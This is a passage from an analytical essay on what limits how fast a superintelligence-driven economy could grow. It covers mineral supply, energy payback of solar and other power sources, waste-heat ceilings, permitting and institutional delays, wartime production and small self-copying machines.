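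Other governments have also restricted exports. Congo has limited its cobalt exports to 96,600 tonnes a year, about a third of recent world production, and cobalt prices rose by around 130 percent. Indonesia bans exports of nickel ore. The IEA reports that gallium and two of the restricted rare earths cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Refineries also depend on supplies that can fail. Refiners of copper, nickel and lithium use sulphuric acid, which became much more expensive when fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and caused a shortage of sulphur.

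Other countries could build their own refineries, but the IEA estimates that refineries outside the dominant supplier country cost 20 to more than 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. A separate supply chain for rare earth magnets would cost about $60 billion over ten years, roughly what TSMC alone is spending on plants and equipment in 2026. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than equipment and know-how. For one important step in making these magnets, only one company outside China supplies the machines.

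A stockpile could cover some of the wait. The agency estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year. But a stockpile runs down faster in a fast-growing economy. If use doubled every year, a supply that would last 12 months at today's rate would run out in about nine months.

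## Energy

Mining poorer ores and replacing copper with aluminium both take more energy. An economy that doubled every year would also have to double its power supply about as often, and building a power supply takes energy too.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is 10 days.

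No economy can grow faster than its power source allows. Let P be the power supply and T the payback time, so that a new watt of capacity costs as much energy as one watt delivers in time T. If the economy put all its energy into building new capacity, then

dP/dt = P/T.

The power supply would grow at a rate of 1/T and double every 0.69·T. A real economy also needs energy for everything else it does, so its growth rate g is lower:

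g < 1/T.

With ten-day panels, the economy would take at least a week to double.

In the fourth part of his series on the industrial explosion (2026), Binder calculates payback times from the same American input-output tables. Current large solar farms have the longest of any sector in his calculation, about 1.6 years. An economy that ran entirely on them could therefore grow by at most 0.64 a year, doubling every 1.1 years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar electricity lowers the maximum growth rate of the whole economy from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, which lengthens its doubling time from seven months to 17.

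Other estimates for solar power are shorter. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) cites a figure of 0.9 to 1.1 years from Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute. Part of the difference probably comes from how studies count energy. Studies of this kind usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, and that fuel contains two or three times as much energy as the electricity.

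### A solar farm that lasts one year

Binder then asks how short the payback time could become with technology that nobody has built yet but that obeys known chemistry. Making a material from what is in the ground takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Gibbs free energy. Aluminium ore is mostly aluminium bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram of metal. Today's smelters use about 54. The best ironworks are also within a factor of about two of their minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly changed these ratios. A superintelligence could therefore save little energy by improving smelters, but a great deal by using less metal.

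Ordinary solar panels are heavy because they have to survive about 25 years of weather. If the economy doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough, because newer panels will vastly outnumber it by then. Binder's design is a plastic film, like the sheets farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower layer absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through.

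A square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film turns a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At 40 joules a second, the film takes about 28 hours to produce the energy used to make it.

The system takes longer to generate the energy used to make its other parts. The table shows how many days of output it takes to make each part when batteries supply power at night.

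| Distance to users | Film | Wires and converters | Batteries | Total payback | Total at the chemical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.6 days | 0.8 days | 1.9 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 1.8 days | 6.6 days | 2.0 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 2.3 days | 23.8 days | 2.2 days | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

When factories are 1,000 kilometres from the panels, the wires and converters require more than three times as much energy as the film. Putting the factories beside the panels would therefore save more energy than any improvement in the panels.

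Chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of battery material can hold, and they also make the material take a lot of energy to produce. A battery therefore usually takes much more energy to build than it can store at one time. Binder would avoid this problem by storing energy in iron ore, which is nearly free. An iron-air battery turns the ore into iron as it charges and lets the iron rust to release the energy. It returns only about 55 percent of the electricity put into it, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion, but a lithium-ion battery needs roughly ten times as much material to store the same amount.

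Some of these parts do not exist yet at the necessary scale or quality. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody mass-produces them, and Binder's film would have to protect them outdoors for a year. The battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Using an older catalyst would be a small loss, lowering the battery's efficiency to about 50 percent. A weaker film would matter more but would not change the conclusion. If the film needed ten times as much material, the payback time at 1,000 kilometres would rise from about 10 days to about 27, still far less than a year.

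### Factories and delays

The ten days include the energy that goes directly into the solar farm, but not the energy used to build the smelters, film plants and trucks that produce it. This omission hardly matters in today's economy, because a smelter makes metal for decades, and each tonne accounts for little of the energy used to build it. But in an economy that grows at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so when growth is very fast, most machines are new and have not yet produced much.

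For example, aluminium smelting accounts for about three of the ten days. A smelting pot needs about 16 days to make metal that embodies as much energy as the pot itself. If the average pot is only 19 days old, the pots add 16/19 to the energy cost of the metal, and the three days become five and a half. Adding up such costs over 36 industrial processes, Binder gets a payback time that depends on the growth rate:

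T = 10.4 + 154·g,

where T is in days and g is the growth rate per day. Setting g equal to 1/T gives a rate of about 0.054 a day, or one doubling every 13 days. Without the cost of the factories, the minimum would have been about seven days.

Construction also takes time. Binder estimates that robots need two to three weeks to build most of the plants. The hottest ones take up to five weeks because their furnace linings crack if heated too fast. Even after construction, a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Including these delays raises the minimum doubling time from 13 days to 16.

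This assumes that the factories stand next to one another. If materials are delayed by up to 12 days at every step between mine and solar field, the doubling time is still between about ten days and a month for the designs Binder considers. The doubling time would be longer if every step took three weeks, the time Hotz gives for a boat from China.

Claude, an AI model, helped design the system, chose the materials for each plant and estimated how long construction would take, so the exact figure of 16 days deserves little trust. But Binder repeated the calculation with factories as heavy as today's and got a doubling time of 32 days. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on unusually light factories, although it still assumes that the film and batteries work.

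How fast the economy could make everything else it needs is more uncertain. Binder counts the trucks and robots that install the solar fields, but not those used elsewhere or the chips that control them. He concedes that such complicated machines could take longer to multiply than the power supply. With present technology, even free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. If other industries used two-thirds of all power, Binder's formula would give a doubling time of 29 days instead of 13, before accounting for any lags. His result removes one reason to think that growth must stay near one doubling a year, but does not show that an economy could double in weeks.

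### Winter, coal and reactors

Binder's batteries can supply power overnight but not through a dark winter. Beck, a physicist at the University of Bern, has calculated how much energy it would take to provide reliable power in Central Europe, where calm, cloudy weather can last for weeks. He measures the energy return, which is the electricity a system delivers in its lifetime divided by the energy needed to build and maintain it. A system with a return below one uses more energy than it delivers. For a mix of 80 percent wind and 20 percent solar power, the return is 10.7 to 16.0 if the timing of the supply doesn't matter. It falls to between 3.4 and 7.7 if stored hydrogen covers the seasonal gaps, and to between 0.7 and 2.3 with 24 hours of battery storage.

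These figures imply much slower growth. If the equipment lasts 30 years, a return of 3.4 to 7.7 means the system takes roughly four to nine years to produce as much energy as was used to make it, so an economy that relied on such a system would take at least three to six years to double. But Beck's figures are for present equipment in a region with poor winter sun, and he presents them as a benchmark rather than a forecast. A robot economy could put its panels in sunny deserts, use batteries that take less energy to make, and let some factories slow down in cloudy weather.

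Casey Handmer's company, Terraform Industries, is developing synthetic fuels made with solar power. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy* (2025), that a data centre in sunnier Texas with a day's worth of batteries would almost never lose power if it had about 2.5 times as many panels as a calculation from average sunshine would give. In Binder's design, that many extra panels would add about three days to the payback time, plus some time for larger converters.

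Fossil fuels would allow faster growth than today's solar farms. In Binder's tables, power stations that burn them take about a month to produce as much energy as was used to build them, and oil and gas wells take about 40 days. Binder excludes fossil fuels because they are finite and because burning them would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates the world's resources of coal, oil and gas at about 640,000 exajoules, enough for roughly a thousand years at today's total rate of energy use. An economy that doubled every year would use them up in nine and a half years and release more than fifteen times as much carbon dioxide as the air now holds.

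A critic could reasonably answer that a fast-growing economy would start with fossil fuels anyway. Three yearly doublings would use about as much energy as the world now uses in ten years, or around 1 percent of fossil fuel resources. That would seriously damage the climate but would not exhaust the fuel. In the near term, equipment is scarcer than gas. Handmer said in 2025 that manufacturers had already sold every gas turbine they could make until about 2030, and that investors hesitate to fund new turbine factories because solar power may undercut them. He said solar production, by contrast, was doubling every two to two and a half years, and that land, permits and grid connections caused the worst delays. Handmer has a commercial interest in cheap solar power, but he admits that most forecasters he respects expect solar to replace gas more slowly than he does.

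Nuclear reactors might eventually take only days or weeks to generate as much energy as it took to build them too, but Binder expects their size to make them slow to build. If a reactor generated that much energy in five weeks but took five years to build, with materials going in at a steady pace, a fleet of such reactors could double only about every ten and a half months. Small reactors from a production line might be much faster. Fuel is another difficulty, because known uranium resources would supply the whole world's energy for only about nine years in present reactors. Breeder reactors, which turn ordinary uranium into fuel, could extend this to centuries at today's rate of use.

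Binder leaves fusion out because it remains speculative and would probably need large plants as well. That is reasonable for a cautious estimate, but a superintelligence might well solve fusion's remaining technical problems. Fuel would then be plentiful. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in seawater holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all coal, oil, gas and uranium together.

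### From 18 terawatts to 1,000

Binder puts the world's present energy use at 18 terawatts. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that used 1,000 terawatts would be about 56 times as large as today's, which is slightly under six doublings. That growth would take less than six years at one doubling a year, or about three months at one doubling every 16 days.

At 40 watts per square metre, 1,000 terawatts of solar power would need 25 million square kilometres of panels, a sixth of the world's land. Covering all land would provide about 6,000 terawatts, only two and a half doublings more. Shortages of scarce elements might force a switch to a different type of solar cell well before that point.

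Nachtrieb, of MIT, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, apply the same arithmetic to much larger limits. If demand starts at D and grows at a rate r, it reaches a limit L after

t = ln(L/D)/r.

For a fuel that runs out, such as coal, they add up consumption over time, but the result is similar. The last column below shows the results of their method for an economy that doubles every year.

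| Limit | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 15% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium run out | 115 years | 34 years | 9.5 years |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 300 years | 60 years | 13 years |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to boiling point | 330 years | 67 years | 14 years |
| Deuterium in the sea runs out | 680 years | 147 years | 34 years |
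| Energy use equals the whole output of the Sun | 1,020 years | 204 years | 44 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith chose 15 percent because AI's electricity use has recently grown at that rate. But AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and the table assumes that all energy use grows at the same rate. If AI's energy use alone grew that fast, it would take about 40 years to reach the level at which the table starts. The dates are therefore a poor forecast for the present economy, but they are more relevant to an economy of self-reproducing machines, in which all energy use could grow at 15 percent or faster.

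More efficient machines would only slightly delay the point at which the economy reaches these limits. If every product took half as much energy to make and use, the economy could double once more before reaching the same limit.

### Waste heat

The boiling point of the oceans is a very generous limit on energy use. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about Nachtrieb and Smith's work, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before the oceans boiled.

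Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it first moved a car or ran a computer. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating infrared light into space, and a warmer planet radiates more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to calculate how far the Earth must warm before it can shed the extra heat:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1].

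Here 288 kelvin is the Earth's present average surface temperature, 238 is the sunlight the planet absorbs in watts per square metre, and Q is the waste heat in the same units. Q is now about 0.04, compared with 2.7 for the extra greenhouse effect that people have caused, so waste heat barely affects the climate.

| Warming | Waste heat | Doublings of energy use from today |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1,700 terawatts | 6.4 |
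| 6°C | 10,400 terawatts | 9 |
| 42°C | 88,000 terawatts | 12.1 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 degrees because some research suggests that rapid warming of that size could make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 42 degrees, the upper atmosphere would become so moist that the Earth would start to lose its oceans to space.

The true thresholds are probably lower, because the formula leaves out feedbacks that amplify warming. Melting ice, for example, exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps a little under four watts per square metre, to warm the planet by about 3 degrees. If waste heat caused as much warming per watt, 6 degrees of warming would take only about 4,000 terawatts, which is between seven and eight doublings of today's energy use.

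Solar panels add less heat per unit of electricity than reactors do, because the sunlight they use would have reached the Earth anyway. They warm the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a desert that reflects 30 of them. Black panels there would absorb all 100 and turn 25 into electricity. All 100 eventually become heat, which is 30 more than before, so each unit of electricity adds 1.2 units of heat. On darker ground that reflects only 10 percent of the light, the panels would add 0.4. A nuclear power station adds about three, because it turns only a third of its heat into electricity.

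Producing 1,000 terawatts with black panels in bright deserts would add about 1,200 terawatts of heat, or 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. This is nearly as much as today's extra greenhouse effect. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees.

People could also cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention fine particles in the atmosphere and giant shades in space. But this would reduce the light available for solar power and crops, and even blocking all sunlight would offset only about 120,000 terawatts of waste heat, six thousand times what people produce now. So Davidson and Hadshar's limit of a thousand to ten thousand times today's energy use is hard to reach on Earth. Even the lower end would probably require panels on dark surfaces such as the ocean, large-scale cooling of the planet, or industry in space.

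### Power from space

Handmer points out that solar panels in space can work all the time, so they need no batteries. They also receive about seven times as much sunlight per square metre as panels in a sunny place on the ground. Launching them takes a lot of energy, but not enough to rule them out. A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 megajoules more energy than it had on the ground, and a large rocket burns perhaps fifteen times that much for each kilogram it carries. A film as light as Binder's, if it survived there, would take about two days to produce as much energy as the rocket burned to launch it. Real solar arrays are much heavier because they need a supporting structure and equipment to deliver the power.

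Beaming solar power from orbit to Earth would not avoid the heat limit, because the beam brings in energy that would otherwise have missed the planet, and all of it ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore treat power from space like power from a reactor. Power from space would warm the planet more than the same amount of power from solar panels on dark ground.

The only way to avoid heating the Earth is to move the machines that use the energy into space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and they call solar collection in space the obvious next step if AI's energy use keeps growing. Smith works for a rocket builder, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but computing is a sensible industry to move first because its product weighs nothing. In a vacuum, the machines could get rid of their heat only by radiating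 it. A flat radiator at room temperature emits about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator.

Expanding into space would let an economy grow far larger, but would not prolong exponential growth by much. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would go from using enough energy to boil the Earth to using the Sun's whole output in another 30 years. It would then need other stars, which it could not reach faster than light. The volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth would have to end even if nothing else stopped it.

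## Institutions, authority and consent

Binder's robots could build a solar farm in a few weeks, but an American company that wants to connect one to the public grid usually waits more than five years. People often call such delays institutional. The word covers at least four separate limits:

- permission, such as a building permit or a drug licence
- reorganisation, when a firm has to change how it works before a new technology is much use to it
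- resistance from people who would lose money, work or quiet streets
- accountability, when a decision needs a person or public body that can answer for the result

A superintelligence could ease some of these much more than others.

### Permits and grid connections

The best American figures on grid connections come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) and its 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association summarises. The median power project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier, and the median project that began operating had applied more than five years earlier. Interconnection.fyi, the laboratory's partner in collecting the data, puts the wait until operation at 5.9 years, up from 5.1 in 2024. For the 2025 edition, the laboratory had starting dates for only 72 percent of operating projects.

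Part of the wait is for engineering studies of how new plants would affect the grid. PJM's *Interconnection Study Statistics* (2026) covers the grid that serves 13 mostly eastern states and Washington, DC. In one recent cycle, the three rounds of studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, about 15 months in all. A superintelligence could probably do most of this work in hours, since it is largely calculation on data that the operator and the developers already have. That would cut a five-year wait by about a quarter. It could save more time by showing developers early which projects will fail. Projects that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the cycle, and each withdrawal can change the study results for the remaining projects.

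A project also needs land, local permits, equipment, lenders and a buyer for its power. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75 percent. More than 40 percent withdraw even after signing a connection agreement, so something other than permission to connect often stops them. Many probably applied speculatively, to hold a place in the queue.

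Environmental reviews also mix work and waiting. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 environmental impact statements that federal agencies completed between 2010 and 2018. Half took more than about three and a half years, and a quarter took more than six. The rules required only 90 days between publishing a draft and making the decision, to give the public time to comment. Agencies spent most of the remaining time on surveys, drafting, consulting each other and waiting for staff. A superintelligence could do the drafting almost immediately, but a survey of migrating birds would still take a season. In 2023 Congress set a general two-year deadline for these reviews.

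For an economy that could double every year, how much an office approves each year matters more than how long each approval takes. Companies can make up for a constant wait by applying early, just as they can start early on chip plants that take years to build. With a five-year wait, they would have to apply each year for 32 times the capacity they were then building, but an application requires very little equipment. If officials can approve only a fixed amount each year, growth stops being exponential. The United States has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity and adds about 50 a year. At that pace, capacity would take 26 years to double, no matter how quickly robots could build.

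### Electric motors and the rebuilding of factories

A firm with every permit it needs may still take decades to make good use of a new technology. The standard example is the electric motor. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites figures from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David. In 1900, about twenty years after Edison patented his light bulb, 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

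The benefits came late too. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners first used electricity by fitting a motor to each section of shaft, and changed little else. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers could also stop one section for changes without shutting down the rest.

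David and Wright think owners were slow mainly because replacing a plant that still worked did not pay. The comparison an owner makes is roughly this: scrap the old plant now only if

running cost of old plant > running cost of new plant + capital cost of new plant.

Suppose an old plant makes a product for $8. A new plant could make it for $6, plus $3 for construction, or $9 in total, so the owner will keep the old plant until it wears out. If a superintelligence designed a plant with a running cost of $2, the total would be $5, and the owner would benefit from rebuilding at once. The history of electrification is therefore good evidence about technologies with a moderate advantage, but weaker evidence about those with a very large advantage.

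Engineers also needed time to work out the new layouts. A superintelligence could have designed these for them, but it could not so easily have supplied the other conditions. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks. After the United States closed off mass immigration from Europe, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before, which gave firms a new reason to reorganise.

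Old factories would matter much less in an economy that was already growing very fast. If the economy doubled every year for three years, at least seven-eighths of its plants would be less than three years old and would not have needed converting.

### "AI as normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that its transformative effects would take decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products, and expect each to have its own speed limit. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, so their forecast is not really about one, but their main argument would still apply to it. In their newsletter of the same name, they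 write that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly 53 percent of the population adopted generative AI within three years, and 88 percent of organisations use it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is not the same as changing how one works. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day. Their warning about adoption statistics is fair, since a similar measure would have counted a factory with one electric motor as electrified. But their example also supports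 the other side. Usage rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so one product change removed a barrier that had looked like human habit.

Binder argues that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because an employer could give them a task without rebuilding anything. He adds that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few extra years for adoption would hardly change the forecast. His argument is reasonable for office work, but less so for a hospital or a railway, where other people's routines and equipment also have to change.

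Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they pointed out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A new company run by AI from the start might not have to wait either. In a lecture that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, makes future effects very different from past ones. The history of electricity is little guide to that exception, because electric motors could not design factories or persuade people to build them. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens) similarly objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will go on behaving like earlier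 technologies.

### Fukuyama's city water system

Fukuyama once heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good water system looks like, and listed who would obstruct one. The table adds what a superintelligent adviser with no power of its own could do about each obstacle.

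| Obstacle | What the adviser could do | How much that would help |
|---|---|---|
| People do not want to pay more for water | Find a cheaper design and charge poor households less | A lot |
| Unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation | Plan retraining, or payments funded by the savings | Somewhat, if the workers trust the promise |
| Businesses do not want the streets torn up | Use drilling methods that need few trenches, and schedule the work around trade | A lot |
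| The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes | Propose a loan that water bills would repay | Somewhat, because the minister still has to agree |
| Armed "water mafias" profit from the shortage | Measure flows to find where they get their water | Little, unless the police act |

Fukuyama writes that a superintelligence could understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them". This claim is too strong for at least two of the five, because the resistance depends on cost or disruption that a better design could reduce. His claim is more plausible for the mafias and the minister.

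Phnom Penh's water authority overcame many of these obstacles. In 1993 it lost about 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft, and by 2008 only about 6 percent. Its director, Ek Sonn Chan, dismissed corrupt staff, installed meters and cut off powerful customers who would not pay. When he went to disconnect a general, the general held a gun to his head. Ek later returned with armed police. The change required good management, foreign money and the government's support, and it still took about fifteen years. A superintelligence could have supplied the management and perhaps made a better case for the money.

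When many people can each block a project, small improvements in persuasion can greatly raise its chance of approval. If ten groups must agree and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the project has a 35 percent chance of approval. Raising each group's chance to 99 percent raises the project's chance to 90 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, most people in a city without clean water would gain from a new water system, and the adviser would only have to persuade them that this is true.

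The obvious way to deal with those who would lose is to compensate them. If the new system is worth $100 million to the city and costs its opponents $30 million, the city could pay them in full and still gain $70 million. But once the pipes are in the ground, the next mayor could stop the payments, and the workers know this. An adviser could write a better contract, but the workers would still need a court to enforce it.

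### Decisions that someone has to answer for

DeBardeleben counts authority among the few things that computation cannot supply, because it has to come from an institution. Suppose a perfect calculation shows that a new chemical plant will kill one of its million neighbours each year. The calculation doesn't settle whether the neighbours must put up with the plant. Somebody with the right to decide on their behalf has to settle that.

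He also argues, in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), that AI systems lack a check that helps keep people with authority honest. An official who abuses a position may lose it, whereas the consequences of an AI system's misconduct usually fall on the people and organisations around it. He therefore wants institutions to begin by restricting what an AI system can do without review. The asymmetry is real, though he has some interest in the conclusion because he argues that national laboratories like his own will become more valuable as accountable institutions.

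How much human review slows work down depends on how many decisions people insist on reviewing. If a team of AI agents makes 10,000 decisions a day and each review takes ten minutes, checking all of them would occupy about 200 people full time. Checking the most important 1 percent would take two or three. Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s. They still carry two pilots who are responsible for the flight, but the pilots do not slow it down.

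People can give an AI system authority, even though computation alone can't produce it. A legislature could choose to let an AI system approve building permits as soon as next month. Governments can also withdraw permission quickly. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily placed export controls on one of Anthropic's models days after its release.

### War production, special zones and rival states

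The Second World War shows how fast a country can change its industry when nearly everyone agrees that it must. American factories made more than three million cars in 1941. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, and the carmakers turned to tanks, engines and bombers. Military aircraft output rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, four doublings in four years. Shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about eight months to about six weeks. Total American output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944.

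Reorganising American industry for the Second World War took longer than getting permission to do it. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and had completed only a few dozen aircraft by the end of 1942, although in 1944 the plant was making about one an hour. The United States also had advantages that a peacetime economy would lack. About one worker in seven had been unemployed in 1940, so industry could expand without drawing all its new workers from other jobs, and people accepted rationing because they expected it to end. The war is strong evidence that a frightened democracy can remove legal and political obstacles in months, but much weaker evidence that voters would support doing so for faster growth.

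A government can also relax its rules in only one place. China made Shenzhen a special economic zone in 1980, with lower taxes and more freedom for foreign investors. By official figures, the city's economy grew by about 20.7 percent a year for almost four decades, doubling roughly every 3.7 years. Much of this growth came from workers and money moving in from elsewhere, so a whole country could not have matched it. Robot factories could start in such a zone, though, without needing millions of migrants.

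Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, mainly because of competition. If one American state banned robots, he argues, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States refused robots and China did not, China would soon have far more industry. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could stop every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, because at least one would choose to do so.

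He is probably right that someone would want to. But a small country that said yes would need chips and machine tools, and only a few countries make the most advanced ones. Rivals also do not always copy a permissive neighbour. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, although France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. The benefit of reactors was fairly small, however, and Germany could do without them for decades. A country whose neighbour's industry doubled every year would fall far behind within five years.

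Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, so a country that was not the first to build human-level AI could still be the first to industrialise with it. Such a government can clear land with little negotiation and hold down consumption so that more output goes into new factories. China added about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, several times as much as the United States. But authoritarian rule is not enough, since many authoritarian countries build very little, and their officials and state companies also have interests to protect. A ruler might also hesitate to let machines run an economy he could not supervise. The American record in the 1940s suggests that democracies can match this speed in an emergency, so the authoritarian advantage may mostly be the ability to act before an emergency begins.

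### Which institutional limits would hold

The evidence that a limit is firm is stronger if the limit stays in place after the cost of keeping it has become very large. A long delay alone does not show this, because people may never have had much reason to shorten it. Air traffic control comes close, since it has still not been modernised despite decades of expensive delays. Grid connection is a less certain case. Waits grew longer in 2025 even as data centres urgently needed power, but the plants that opened that year had joined the queue around 2019 or 2020, before the current reforms. If projects that applied after the reforms still wait five years, the limit will look much firmer.

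A limit is also weaker if companies can go around it. Some now build power stations at their data centres, which avoids much of the queue for a grid connection. A limit is firmer if it holds in countries that compete with one another. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and nobody is known to have cloned a human being, but this is weak evidence because there is little money in human cloning. A worldwide refusal to build profitable robot factories would be much stronger evidence, but there has been no occasion for one yet.

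People may also want to keep some of these delays. China moved more than a million people to make way for the Three Gorges Dam, and a slower procedure would have given them a better chance to refuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape it, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. That delay leads to more deaths, and better evidence might persuade people to end it. A public hearing or a jury trial, however, is meant to give people time to listen and make up their minds. A superintelligence could prepare a thousand proposals overnight, but a town that wanted to discuss them properly might get through only one or two a week.

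## Very small self-copying machines

Mines, power lines and factories take months or years to build, and people nearby can object. A machine smaller than a speck of dust that copied itself every few hours from air, water and common minerals would avoid most of these delays, and whoever released it might not ask permission. If a superintelligence could make such machines, physical limits would slow it far less than estimates based on steelworks and robot factories suggest.

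The machines might be engineered organisms or products of molecular nanotechnology, which builds things by putting molecules exactly where a designer wants them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this scale as a frontier that AI smarter than people may explore. One of its examples is kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo through nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second.

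### Why small things copy faster

Anything that copies itself has to take in materials and energy through its surface. A ball of radius r has a surface of 4πr² and a volume of 4πr³/3, so

surface / volume = 3/r.

A cell one micrometre across has a million times as much surface for its volume as a ball one metre across. Small machines can also work faster because their parts travel shorter distances. An arm tip moving at one metre a second takes a second to cross a metre and a millionth of a second to cross a micrometre. If a large machine took 12 days to handle its own weight in parts, a version a millionth as long would take about one second.

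This assumes that the smaller arm moves just as fast, but the machines inside cells are much slower. Kinesin's steps are about 8 nanometres long, so 200 steps move it less than two micrometres.

Still, small organisms generally multiply faster than large ones. The table's figures for bacteria and human cells come from Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, those for flies and rats from Davidson and Hadshar, and the one for algae from Binder.

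| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | 10 minutes |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes |
| Fastest algae | about 2 hours |
| HeLa cells, a human cancer line | 17 hours |
| The tuberculosis bacterium | 24 hours |
| Fruit flies | days |
| Rats | about 6 weeks |

Doubling time depends on more than size, since the tuberculosis bacterium is about as small as *E. coli* but takes 72 times as long to double.

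### Davidson and Hadshar's third stage

In the third stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe, robot factories can no longer get faster at building large objects, so designers turn to smaller and smaller machines that together can build a very wide range of things. Davidson and MacAskill now call this stage atomically precise manufacturing.

Davidson and Hadshar guessed how fast such machines could multiply by looking for fast-breeding organisms that might be complex enough to rebuild an economy. They think bacteria are probably too simple. Fruit flies have brains but are weak, and rats are a more cautious comparison. Their estimate that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks comes from these comparisons.

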